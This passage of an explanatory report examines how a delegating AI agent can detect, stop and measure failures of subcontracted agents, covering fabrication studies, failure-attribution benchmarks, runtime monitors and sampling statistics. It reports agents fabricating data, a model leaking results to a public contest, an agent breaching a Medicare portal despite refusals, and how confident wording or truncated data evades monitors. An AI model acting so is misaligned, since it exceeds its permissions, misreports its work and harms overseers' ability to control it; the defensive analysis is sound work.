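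Much simpler classifiers did better. Advani trained them on labelled runs, using little more than the frequency of words and word pairs. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. One classifier, set to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs, caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its flags were false alarms. In 100 runs with seven false successes, it would flag ten runs and find five of the seven.

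The classifiers scored even higher on AppWorld, at 0.95, but there they had to separate false claims from admitted failures, which A can already do by reading the status.

The simple approach also transfers poorly between types of work. A classifier trained on airline conversations scored only about 0.7 on retail ones, and one trained on retail conversations did no better on airline ones, so A would need perhaps 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from its own line of work. Confident wording can also fool the classifier. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, the verdict changed in 20% to 25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges. An agent trained to avoid such flags could presumably learn to write that way.

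### What happens when a tool returns bad data

Advani's recordings show how failed runs ended, but it is harder to tell from them what started the trouble. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, caused the trouble themselves. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and set a particular tool call to fail in one of nine ways. Each task had another route to the right answer. A separate model then compared the final answers with the known ones, over 2,100 runs:

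| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

"Fabricated" is a slightly harsh word here, because it covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent presented as fact. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a sales table. The agent added them correctly but assumed it had all the rows, so it reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

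Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on it. Part of a table is easier to mistake for valid data than a refusal is. To test this, they kept the failing call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it returned a refusal.

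They conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. That is true of their data, but both effects are small. The kind of fault accounted for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%. Fabrication rates still differed between models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smallest Llama model.

Telling agents never to invent values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent that hasn't noticed the gap has no reason to think the instruction applies.

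### A second model with something to check against

Kaynar and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor the agents. An early version only judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so this judge had much the same problem as Advani's.

In the later version, ordinary code does most of the final check. It looks for the answer's main values in the data the tools returned, and recalculates sums, averages and counts where it can. The model checks only whether the answer addresses the question in the task. Once an error has appeared during the run, the model also reviews each step and can tell the agent to try something else.

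With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Both the detection and the advice contributed to the improvement, and the advice came from a stronger model than any of the agents. One agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor helped least when the agent received partial data, where fabrication was most common, reducing the rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted, because it acted only on error messages and a truncated result does not produce one. The final check also helped little, because an answer calculated from half the rows is consistent with the half that the agent received.

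The database job could fail this way. B reads the source in batches of 1,000, and one read returns only 600 rows without an error. B copies 9,600 records and reports that it has copied everything it found. Checking B's report against its own tool results would not reveal the gap, but a count of the source that A made before the job would reveal it as soon as the short batch arrived.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

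A can know that the job has failed without knowing what to fix. If 300 products in the new shop have the wrong picture, C may have mixed up the files, B may have attached them to the wrong records, or B may have sent C an outdated list of product codes. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a measurable problem. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ[i,t] be the run as it would have gone if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. Agent *i* made a decisive error at step *t* if

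Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i,t]) = 0.

When several errors meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause. If C misnamed the files at step 12 and B attached them at step 20, the cause is C's error at step 12, provided that the task would have succeeded with the correct names.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts judged which agent made the decisive error in each run, and at which step, without rerunning the systems. This took them 84 hours in all, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases. When language models attempted the same task, the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best at identifying the step, and it was right in 14.2%.

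For comparison, a random guess would find the right step 19% of the time in the automatically generated systems, whose logs had at most ten steps, and one of the three methods did worse. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy. They were more useful in aggregate, since all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in a hand-built system.

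Results improved in 2026 with *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues). Its method starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the information that each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying without making progress. It picks at most four candidates from these, and a model judges which correction would have saved the run. On Who&When, the method found the right step in 32.8% of runs from the hand-built system and 50.0% of the others, and the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7%, respectively.

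That is a large improvement on 2025 but a small one on the closest rival. The lead of 3.45 percentage points on the hand-built system is two runs out of 58. With three other underlying models, step accuracy fell to 25–29% on the hand-built system and to about 40% on the rest.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small specialised model on thousands of labelled failures. The model identified the agent responsible for the failure in 81.0% of test runs and the step where it went wrong in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, those figures fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. Its predictions were more useful there as hints for a larger model. Adding them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised the share of steps it identified from 22% to 43%. The drop on unfamiliar systems matters more to A than the high score on familiar ones, because a retailer that hires B once has no collection of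 B's past failures to train on.

### How much a fuller record helps

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Suppose C's output shows that it named the files using an old list of product codes. If A can't see C's instructions, it can't tell whether C chose that list or B sent it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

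They built a benchmark of 220 failed runs with full records, including each agent's instructions and inputs and the set-up of the system. An AI agent that searched these records for the cause got the following results:

| What the record contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs, without the system's set-up | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and set-up, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
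| The full record | 66% | 30% |

The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points (a reported relative gain of 76%), but seven steps in ten were still wrong. Rerunning parts of the job to test suspected causes brought step accuracy to 33%. In all these tests, the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy with the full record fell to 26%.

More information can't settle every case, because people may disagree about what counts as the cause. The benchmark by Chen, Wang and colleagues attributes a failure to the missed check if an agent had the job of checking for an error and missed it. If B had agreed to compare C's file names with the product list before attaching the pictures, this rule would select B at step 20, because B could still have saved the job. Zhang and colleagues' rule would still select C at step 12, where the first decisive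 error occurred. A therefore needs to know who had agreed to check what. The difference also means that accuracy figures from the two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing.

### What detection requires of a monitor

No single signal would catch all the failures in the database job, so A needs several that fail in different ways:

| Signal | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
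| B's heartbeat | A crash or lost connection | A loop, or wrong data |
| Row count in the new database | A stalled transfer | Prices in the wrong column |
| Each batch compared with the source | Missing or altered records | Correct copies that the shop can't use |
| A trial purchase in the new shop | The $20 shirt on sale for 20 cents | Faults in products that A did not try |

Of these checks, only the trial purchase tests whether the records serve the retailer's purpose. It would be an odd requirement in a contract for moving data, and B might reasonably object to losing its fee over it. But to detect failure, A can use any signal that helps, including checks that B never agreed to pass.

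A also needs access to the process. The row count shows a stall at 4,000 records, but B's tool results might show that the source had started returning empty batches. To trace the wrong pictures, A would need the instructions B gave C as well as the files that came back. Since B and C belong to other companies, A may well have only their outputs, the weakest position in the table of attribution results.

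Finally, A has to tolerate signals that are often wrong. Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of computers can reach agreement even when their failure detectors never stop making mistakes, provided that the mistakes stay within certain limits. The method has to allow for false suspicions. A should likewise expect some flags from Advani's classifier to be false. If a person needs five minutes to check each flagged job, checking ten takes 50 minutes and uncovers about five false successes, which may be worth the time.

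## Stopping or correcting an agent in time

If A only wants to know which jobs failed, it can review the flagged ones the next morning. To rescue a job that is still running, A has to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop B before the damage becomes permanent:

detection delay + decision delay + stopping delay < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose B starts deleting the source records before the counts match, and the deletion takes 40 seconds. A checks the database every 30 seconds, so it notices the deletion within 30 seconds. An automatic pause takes 2 seconds and a human review takes 5 minutes. This example ignores, for now, the snapshot from which A could restore the records.

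With an automatic pause, B stops 2 to 32 seconds after it starts deleting, before the deletion is complete. If a person has to review the case first, B stops after 302 to 332 seconds, more than four minutes too late. Checking more often would not help, since the review alone takes longer than the deletion. A can fix this by having software pause B at once and a person review the case while B waits. A needless pause then takes up five minutes of the hour, which is much less harmful than losing the catalogue.

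A can lose records even if it stops B within 40 seconds. If B deletes 250 records a second and each deletion is final, A loses 4,250 records on average and 8,000 at worst. To lose no more than 1,000, A would have to check every two seconds. But if B runs the deletion as a database transaction, a group of changes that takes effect all at once or not at all, A can still cancel the whole deletion by pausing B at second 32.

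Pausing can also do damage. If B stops between writing a product's description and writing its price, the new database has a product with no price. A and B should agree on safe stopping points, such as the end of each batch, and count the time B needs to reach one as part of the stopping delay.

### Four points of intervention

A can intervene before an action, during a sequence of actions, before anyone uses the result, or afterwards:

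| Intervention | In the database job | Main cost | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A person approves the delete command before it runs | B waits for the answer | Harm from actions that need no approval |
| Check during a sequence | A monitor follows B's actions and can pause it | Computing time and needless pauses | Harm done before the pattern is clear |
| Hold on the result | The shop keeps using the old database until the new one passes its checks | A later launch | Side effects along the way, such as reading customer data |
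| Reversal afterwards | A restores the source from its snapshot | Extra storage and repair work | Harm that no copy can undo, such as a leak |

If B needs approval to act, a person can block a harmful action before it starts instead of rushing to stop it. One five-minute approval for the delete command fits easily into the hour. But if B writes the records in 1,000 batches and a person spends five minutes on each, the approvals take about 83 hours, so A has to choose in advance which actions justify the delay.

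Some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that finds a mug, fills it with water, picks it up, finds a laptop and pours the water on it. A monitor can still stop the robot before it pours. In other cases no single step looks wrong. B might ask for a few more database connections every minute, always within its limit, until the retailer's customers can no longer check out.

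A hold gives A more time to check a result rather than making A check faster. Orzechowski and colleagues used a hold in their storage experiment, releasing an agent's report only after a check had confirmed the result. If the new shop stays closed until A has made a trial purchase, A can take an hour to discover that the $20 shirt is priced at 20 cents. But a hold protects only against harm that would come from using the result.

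A can undo B's changes only if A took a snapshot before B started. Even then, restoring the snapshot would erase any price changes that staff made in the meantime. Leaked information is even harder to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack but also submitted them to a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record entries cite it. The leak did little harm because it revealed a useful training method, but a leaked customer list would be just as hard to recall.

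### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitor examines the program's actions one at a time and ends the program if the next action would break the rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, rules which require that some bad thing never happens. For a rule *P*, this means:

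if a run breaks P, then some finite beginning of that run already breaks P, however the run continues

B's deletion term is a safety property. The first early deletion violates it permanently, so the monitor can block that deletion and end the run. The monitor can base its decision on all of B's earlier actions, so A could enforce "send no files outside the company after reading a customer table", even though sending files is normally part of B's job.

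As with the Airlock, halting B can't enforce the transfer term, because it doesn't move any records. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A can only observe the arrival of minute 60. B's queries to the customer tables could be of either kind, so whether A can enforce the rule depends on where it puts the monitor. If A learns of the queries from the access log, they have already run, but a gate in front of the database could refuse them.

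Other rules are impossible to judge from a single run. For example, to check the rule "The product descriptions must reveal nothing about customers", A would have to know whether B would have written something different if the customer data had been different. A can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on reading customer tables, though this also forbids harmless queries.

AgentSpec applies such rules to agents built on language models. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For B's deletion, a rule might be:

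- Trigger: B is about to run a delete command.
- Check: the counts in the two databases do not match.
- Response: stop.

The software can apply a rule before an action runs, after its result comes back, or when the agent declares the task finished. Besides halting the agent, the software can prompt the user to confirm, make the model reconsider its plan, or carry out an action chosen in advance. In the database job, that action could be to take a fresh backup before letting B continue.

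Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe code and prevented every hazardous act by a household robot in ten categories of danger. The rules also kept a self-driving system within traffic law in all the scenarios they tested. The checks took milliseconds. With the rules in place, the robot completed 54% of safe tasks, down from 59%.

The detailed results for code are more mixed. The researchers gave an agent 750 risky requests. It tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless.

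The researchers also wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show how well the method works against dangers already described. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a much older model than today's best, caught 87% of risky code in cases o1 had not seen, but prevented violations in only five of eight driving scenarios. A delegator could use rules like these for dangers it can name in advance, but it would need another kind of monitoring for the rest.

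### How much intervention a task needs

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, uses three factors to decide how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. Stakes are how serious a failure could be, which is high for an agent with access to personal financial data and low for one that schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. The report classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. More affordances make failures subtler and more likely to spread from one step to the next.

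These factors affect different parts of the time condition. Reversibility determines how long A has to act, stakes determine how much harm results from acting too late, and affordances make detection harder. The framework has no formula for combining them, so it doesn't establish whether a minor, irreversible mistake deserves more attention than a serious, reversible one.

B's job rates fairly high on all three, but A can lower those ratings before the work starts. It can give B a login without access to the customer tables, withhold permission to delete until the counts match, and limit B to a fixed set of tools. Each of these probably takes less effort than watching B closely for an hour.

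Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, respond to people who conclude that restricting agents is better than monitoring them. They argue that restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the others. Srikumar is also an author of the Partnership on AI report, so the two works are not independent support for monitoring. Still, their argument fits the database job, where none of the restrictions above would have caught the prices in cents. Restrictions do reduce the number of things that A has to watch for, and they work even when nobody is watching.

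### Replacing an agent without making things worse

After pausing B, A still has to get the records moved. Tomašev and colleagues describe a cycle in which the delegator monitors the task, diagnoses the cause of any problem, considers possible responses and carries one out. The trigger may come from outside, such as a cancelled task or a broken service that B depends on. It may also come from B, for example if B goes over budget, fails an intermediate check or stops answering.

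A's response can range from changing B's batch size to splitting up the whole task again and reassigning the pieces. Urgency determines how long A can spend choosing. If the failure is reversible, A can automatically give the work to another agent. If it is irreversible and the task is critical, A should end the task immediately or call in a person. For example, A can reassign a stalled transfer, but it should end an early deletion immediately, or pause it and then call in a person.

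A and B can shorten the decision delay by writing the response into their contract. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent, its payment and the missed checkpoint that triggers the switch. A would then not need to look for a replacement at minute 25.

Replacing agents too readily can make the system unstable. Suppose B has stalled at 4,000 records and A has 35 minutes left for the other 6,000. Another agent, D, moves 300 records a minute and needs four minutes to log in and learn the layout of the tables, so it would finish at minute 49. But suppose B recovers and works about as fast as D, and both have slow spells. If A switches agents after every two minutes of work because the current one looks slower, and each switch takes four minutes, the agents will have moved at most 3,300 of the 6,000 records by minute 60.

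Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task can oscillate like this between barely qualified agents, and that a single failure can set off a chain of reassignments. They suggest cooling-off periods before agents can bid for the task again, or fees that rise with frequent reassignment. In the example, if A had to wait 15 minutes between switches, D could work for 11 minutes after its set-up. Even if A then switched back to B needlessly, the job would finish at minute 53.

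A cooling-off period also keeps a bad replacement in place. If D starts putting prices in the wrong column at minute 30, A should not have to wait until minute 40 to act. The restriction should apply to reassigning the work, never to pausing an agent. A also needs to record each replacement and repair. Otherwise, a job that A rescued will appear in B's performance record as one that B did well.

### False alarms and human reviewers

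Most actions in a normal job are harmless, and this makes alarms less reliable than the monitor's error rates suggest. Suppose B carries out the job in 1,000 actions, two of which are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Actions | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Harmless | 998 | 1% | 10.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 11.8 |

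The monitor classifies 99% of harmless actions correctly, but only one action in 500 is harmful, so roughly 85% of its alarms are false. For every 1,000 actions, it raises about 12 alarms, of which about two are real.

If A pauses B for a five-minute human review at every alarm, the pauses add up to 59 minutes, and B would miss its deadline even if it did nothing wrong. A could pause B only for irreversible actions and let it keep working during the other reviews. A person would still spend nearly an hour reviewing alarms from a one-hour job.

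A second automatic check would reduce the reviewers' work. If it took a few seconds, confirmed 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 90% of the false ones, only 2.6 alarms per job would reach a person, and reviewing them would take 13 minutes. But the expected number of missed harmful actions would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 per job. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same confident wording can cause errors in both, the second check will catch fewer of the first one's errors.

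This arrangement also saves computing time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for its "constitutional classifiers", which check a model's output for policy violations, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic now runs a light check on everything and a more intensive one on the small share that the light check flags. The saving may differ for monitors that check an agent's actions.

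Too many alarms wear down cybersecurity teams. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those working in security operations centres experience burnout. Agents may be harder to review than network traffic, because the reviewer often needs to know the subject. When a bank's agent rejects a customer, for example, someone has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Tomašev and colleagues add that reading long records of an agent's reasoning and switching between tasks make reviewers worse at finding errors.

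A reviewer who has dismissed ten false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm without looking. If that happens with half of the real alarms, the effective catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, even though the monitor works as well as before. Reid and colleagues warn that in systems with many agents, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Adding an approval step for each new risk can therefore make reviewers check the most important requests less carefully.

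Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents need more than a human in the loop. They distinguish steering an agent from monitoring it in real time or auditing it afterwards. A reviewer monitoring B might see that it is about to delete the source but have no way to pause it.

### Monitors in use in 2026

OpenAI built one of these monitors after a model that works alone for long periods repeatedly took actions that its users had not wanted and that earlier tests had not revealed. This happened during limited use inside the company, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Many of the existing controls had judged one action at a time, so the new monitor follows the whole sequence and checks for signs that the model is crossing a limit set by the user or the company. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Pausing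 before the user reviews the alarm is the order that works for the 40-second deletion.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was low severity. The post gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to shut down, which did no harm only because it timed out. Its outcome was low severity, but a delegator choosing a monitor would care more about the harm the command could have done.

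OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before the 20 July post. That is encouraging, though some evasions may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor interrupt too often, and has since been trying to reduce needless pauses without weakening the monitor.

In a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, cited by Srikumar and Nguyen, Google DeepMind expects to need increasingly costly measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath in August 2026 that the company had moved a lot of computing power to new monitoring systems, according to an excerpt on the blog thezvi. Srikumar and Nguyen think mature tools for monitoring agents on a large scale do not yet exist, and point to an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March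 before anyone caught it.

### The Medicare portal

In another 2026 case, detection took weeks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching health spending during an internal evaluation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, it reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it learned of this in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity begun partly because of a separate incident in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September.

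Detection therefore took at least six weeks, and the government learned of the access 84 days after it happened. By August, pausing the agent could not have helped, because the information it had accessed was already out of the government's control.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". Nobody intervened in time to limit the damage, which was small because of what the portal held.

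Late detection was still of some use. The government began a forensic investigation and a review of how it handles incidents involving AI, and a minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected site. These steps could have started sooner. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August, it took another ten days to tell the government, which could not protect its systems from the problem until then.

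There had also been a warning sign in June. Albanese said the portal had clearly been refusing some of the agent's requests. A monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions could look for an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. But the refusals came from the government's server, while OpenAI controlled the agent. Intervening in June would have required someone at OpenAI to notice the refusals in the agent's own record, or the portal's operator to notice the pattern and cut off access.

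The same gap exists between A and C. If C opens the wrong files and only B notices, A's detection delay includes the time B takes to report it. A could require B to report such errors immediately, but A should also issue C's access itself so that it can withdraw that access without waiting for B.

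## Measuring an agent's performance from monitored work

Suppose the retailer runs a marketplace, and another thousand shops on it have catalogues to move. A now needs to know how often B would succeed on jobs like this one. Performance measurement means estimating how an agent will do on a stated class of tasks. In symbols, A wants to estimate

p = P(success | task type, difficulty, conditions, agent version)

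Each finished job gives A one observation of p. A good agent can fail a job and a poor one can succeed by luck, so a single verdict barely changes A's estimate, even though it decides whether B gets its $200.

### What to record about each job

Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, a team keeps a registry of the work it delegates, with past performance attached. Reviewers log error rates, types of error, review time and how often they accepted bad work. For B's job, an entry might look like this:

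| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task type | Moving a product catalogue with images |
| Difficulty | 10,000 records, with a change of price format |
| Conditions | 60 minutes, live database, no access to customer tables |
| Agent version | B's model, instructions and tools on that date |
| Result | All records matched at minute 48; a trial purchase then found prices 100 times too low |

Success rates vary widely between types of task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on the same small model, Qwen-3-8B, on three benchmarks. The agents succeeded on 57% of questions that required combining several facts, 19% of general assistant tasks and 6% of simulated household tasks.

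Difficulty also matters within a single type of task. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave a coding agent 150 software repairs and ran each one eight times. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs, but it completed 77 of the repairs every time and 28 of them never. Someone choosing which repairs to include could therefore have produced a success rate anywhere from 0% to 100% for the same agent.

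Conditions include time and resource limits. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) concludes that an agent's score holds only under the limits used in the test and the test's rules about what survives an interruption. If B has moved catalogues only with a two-hour limit, its record is weak evidence of how it would perform with a one-hour limit.

The result may also need a later addition. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that true results for deployed systems often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never arrive. Here B met every term, so the contract verdict stays Fulfilled, but the performance record should add that the shop could not use the prices.

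### How little a short record proves

Suppose A checks 100 randomly chosen jobs and finds no failures. If B's true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *f* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. For 100 jobs the limit is about 3%, so although B may never fail, its record can't rule out three failures in every hundred jobs.

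| Clean checks | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits assume that the checks catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If A's checks catch only half of B's failures, 100 checks that find no failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

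They also assume independent trials. The 10,000 records in one catalogue aren't independent, because a single mistake about the price format would spoil all of them, so A has only one observation for that kind of failure.

Comparing agents takes even more data. If B succeeds 95% of the time and a rival 90%, A needs about 430 jobs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Rare failures are even harder to measure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so a tester would need about 2,800 random runs, on average, to see one failure.

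### When the agent changes

An agent's past record may not reflect its current performance if its model has changed. Suppose B has done 100 clean jobs, but its owner installed a new model after the ninetieth. A has only ten clean jobs by which to judge the current B, and these are consistent with a failure rate of 26%.

Shen and colleagues also ran their 150 repairs with a much smaller model in the same surrounding software, and the success rate fell from 68% to 34%. An ordinary update would probably change less, so this drop is larger than A should usually expect. But B might keep its name, price and login even after a switch that large, and A would not know unless B's owner had agreed to announce new versions.

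Discarding every old job after each minor update would leave A with almost no data. As a compromise, A can give old results less weight, as *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) does in a mathematical model of delegation. This keeps the estimate current but makes it depend on an assumed starting value, because the estimate moves back towards that value as records age. In one example, an agent with a true success rate of 80% gets an estimate of 67% if the starting value is zero and 75% if it is one half.

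A could instead have both versions of B move the same set of test catalogues. This would take computing time with every update and would measure B's performance only on the kinds of catalogue in the set.

### Random and targeted checks

The 100 clean jobs were a random sample. In practice, A would rather check the jobs that look suspicious, since most of the failures are among them.

Suppose B moves 1,000 catalogues and 50 of the moves fail, a rate of 5%. A's monitor flags 100 jobs, of which 30 failed. The other 20 failures are among the 900 jobs with no flag. A can afford to check 100 jobs thoroughly:

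| Jobs that A checks | Failures found on average | Failure rate among checked jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged jobs | 30 | 30% |
| 100 jobs at random | 5 | 5% |
| 50 random flagged jobs and 50 random others | 16 | 16% |

Checking only flagged jobs finds the most failures, but it makes B's failure rate look six times higher than it is. Random checks give a fair estimate but miss most of the failures. The mixed sample also overstates the rate, but A can correct for this because it knows each job's chance of being selected.

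The correction gives each checked job a weight of 1 ÷ *q*, where *q* is that chance. If *N* is the number of jobs,

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of 1 ÷ q over all the failures found

A flagged job had a 1 in 2 chance of being checked, so each one checked counts as two jobs. Any other job had a 1 in 18 chance, so each one checked counts as 18. On average, A finds 15 failures among the flagged jobs and 1.1 among the others, which gives an estimated failure rate of (15 × 2 + 1.1 × 18) ÷ 1,000, or about 5%. The typical error of this estimate is about 1.9 percentage points, slightly less than the 2.1 for random checks, which would find a third as many failures.

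*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same weighting when testers choose new tasks based on earlier results. It also includes a method for correcting the errors of a cheap, imperfect judge.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that weighting makes an estimate less reliable when a few failures carry most of the weight. Each failure that A finds among the unflagged jobs raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on chance. Shifting more checks to the flagged jobs would find more failures but make the estimate vary even more.

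A also has to record the chances and the results. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists complete logs of actions, probabilities and outcomes among the conditions for this kind of correction, and notes that weighting can't recover what a fixed rule always excludes. For example, if A never checks catalogues with fewer than 500 products, weighting can't show how B does on them.

### Masking

Even a perfectly random sample can mislead A if reviewers repair B's work before anyone records the result. Suppose B succeeds unaided in 80% of jobs, and reviewers repair 75% of its failures. The record then shows a success rate of

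0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95

If B's owner switches to a cheaper model and B's unaided rate falls to 60%, the record shows

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.90

B's unaided performance has fallen by 20 percentage points, but its recorded performance has fallen by only five. This effect, called masking, occurs when repairs hide an agent's own error rate, and it delays detection. To have an 80% chance of detecting the decline, A would need about 80 jobs from before the change and 80 from after it if it could see B's unaided results, but about 430 from each period if it saw only the repaired ones.

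The record might not show the decline at all. If the reviewers worked harder and repaired 87.5% of failures, the success rate would stay at 95%. They would then be repairing 35 jobs in every hundred instead of 15, and a manager who looked only at the success rate would not know why they were so busy.

Azevedo measures masking by dividing the success rate after correction by the rate before it. For B, this index rises from 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19 to 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. In Azevedo's example, the corrected rate is 90% and the uncorrected estimate is 67%, which gives an index of 1.35. Azevedo concludes that correction makes the system look 35% more competent than it is. This overstates the effect of the repairs, because the 67% is the discounted estimate from the earlier example, for an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time. The corrected rate is only 12.5% higher than that true rate.

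The model also shows how masking uses up the reviewers' spare capacity. If reviewers check jobs at random and repair a share *c* of the failures they see, they have to check at least this share of all jobs:

(target rate − unaided rate) ÷ ((1 − unaided rate) × c)

To deliver 90% success when B succeeds on 80% of jobs, the delegator must check 67% of all jobs. When B's success rate is 60%, the delegator must check every job, and if that rate falls further, overall success will drop below 90% unless the delegator gets better at repairing failed jobs.

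Azevedo ran simulations in which agents with better scores received more authority. When the policy used only corrected scores, it gave agents 36% too much authority. In a simulated chain of five agents, each building on the corrected output of the one before, the index rose from 1.77 at the first agent to 2.20 at the last. In the database job, B might likewise tidy up C's image files before A sees them, which would make C look better than it is.

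These results all come from a simulator that uses the same assumptions as the theory, so their agreement with the theory shows that the mathematics is consistent, not that real agents behave this way. The simulated reviewers always catch the same share of errors, and the agents never adapt to being corrected. Azevedo also applies the index to a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, where the review stage had a success rate of 62% before correction and 90% after. The paper calls this case "semi-real", but describes its empirical validation overall as synthetic. Although the arithmetic of masking holds without the simulations, the 36% figure depends on them, so A should not use it to predict its own error.

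### Runs that someone stopped

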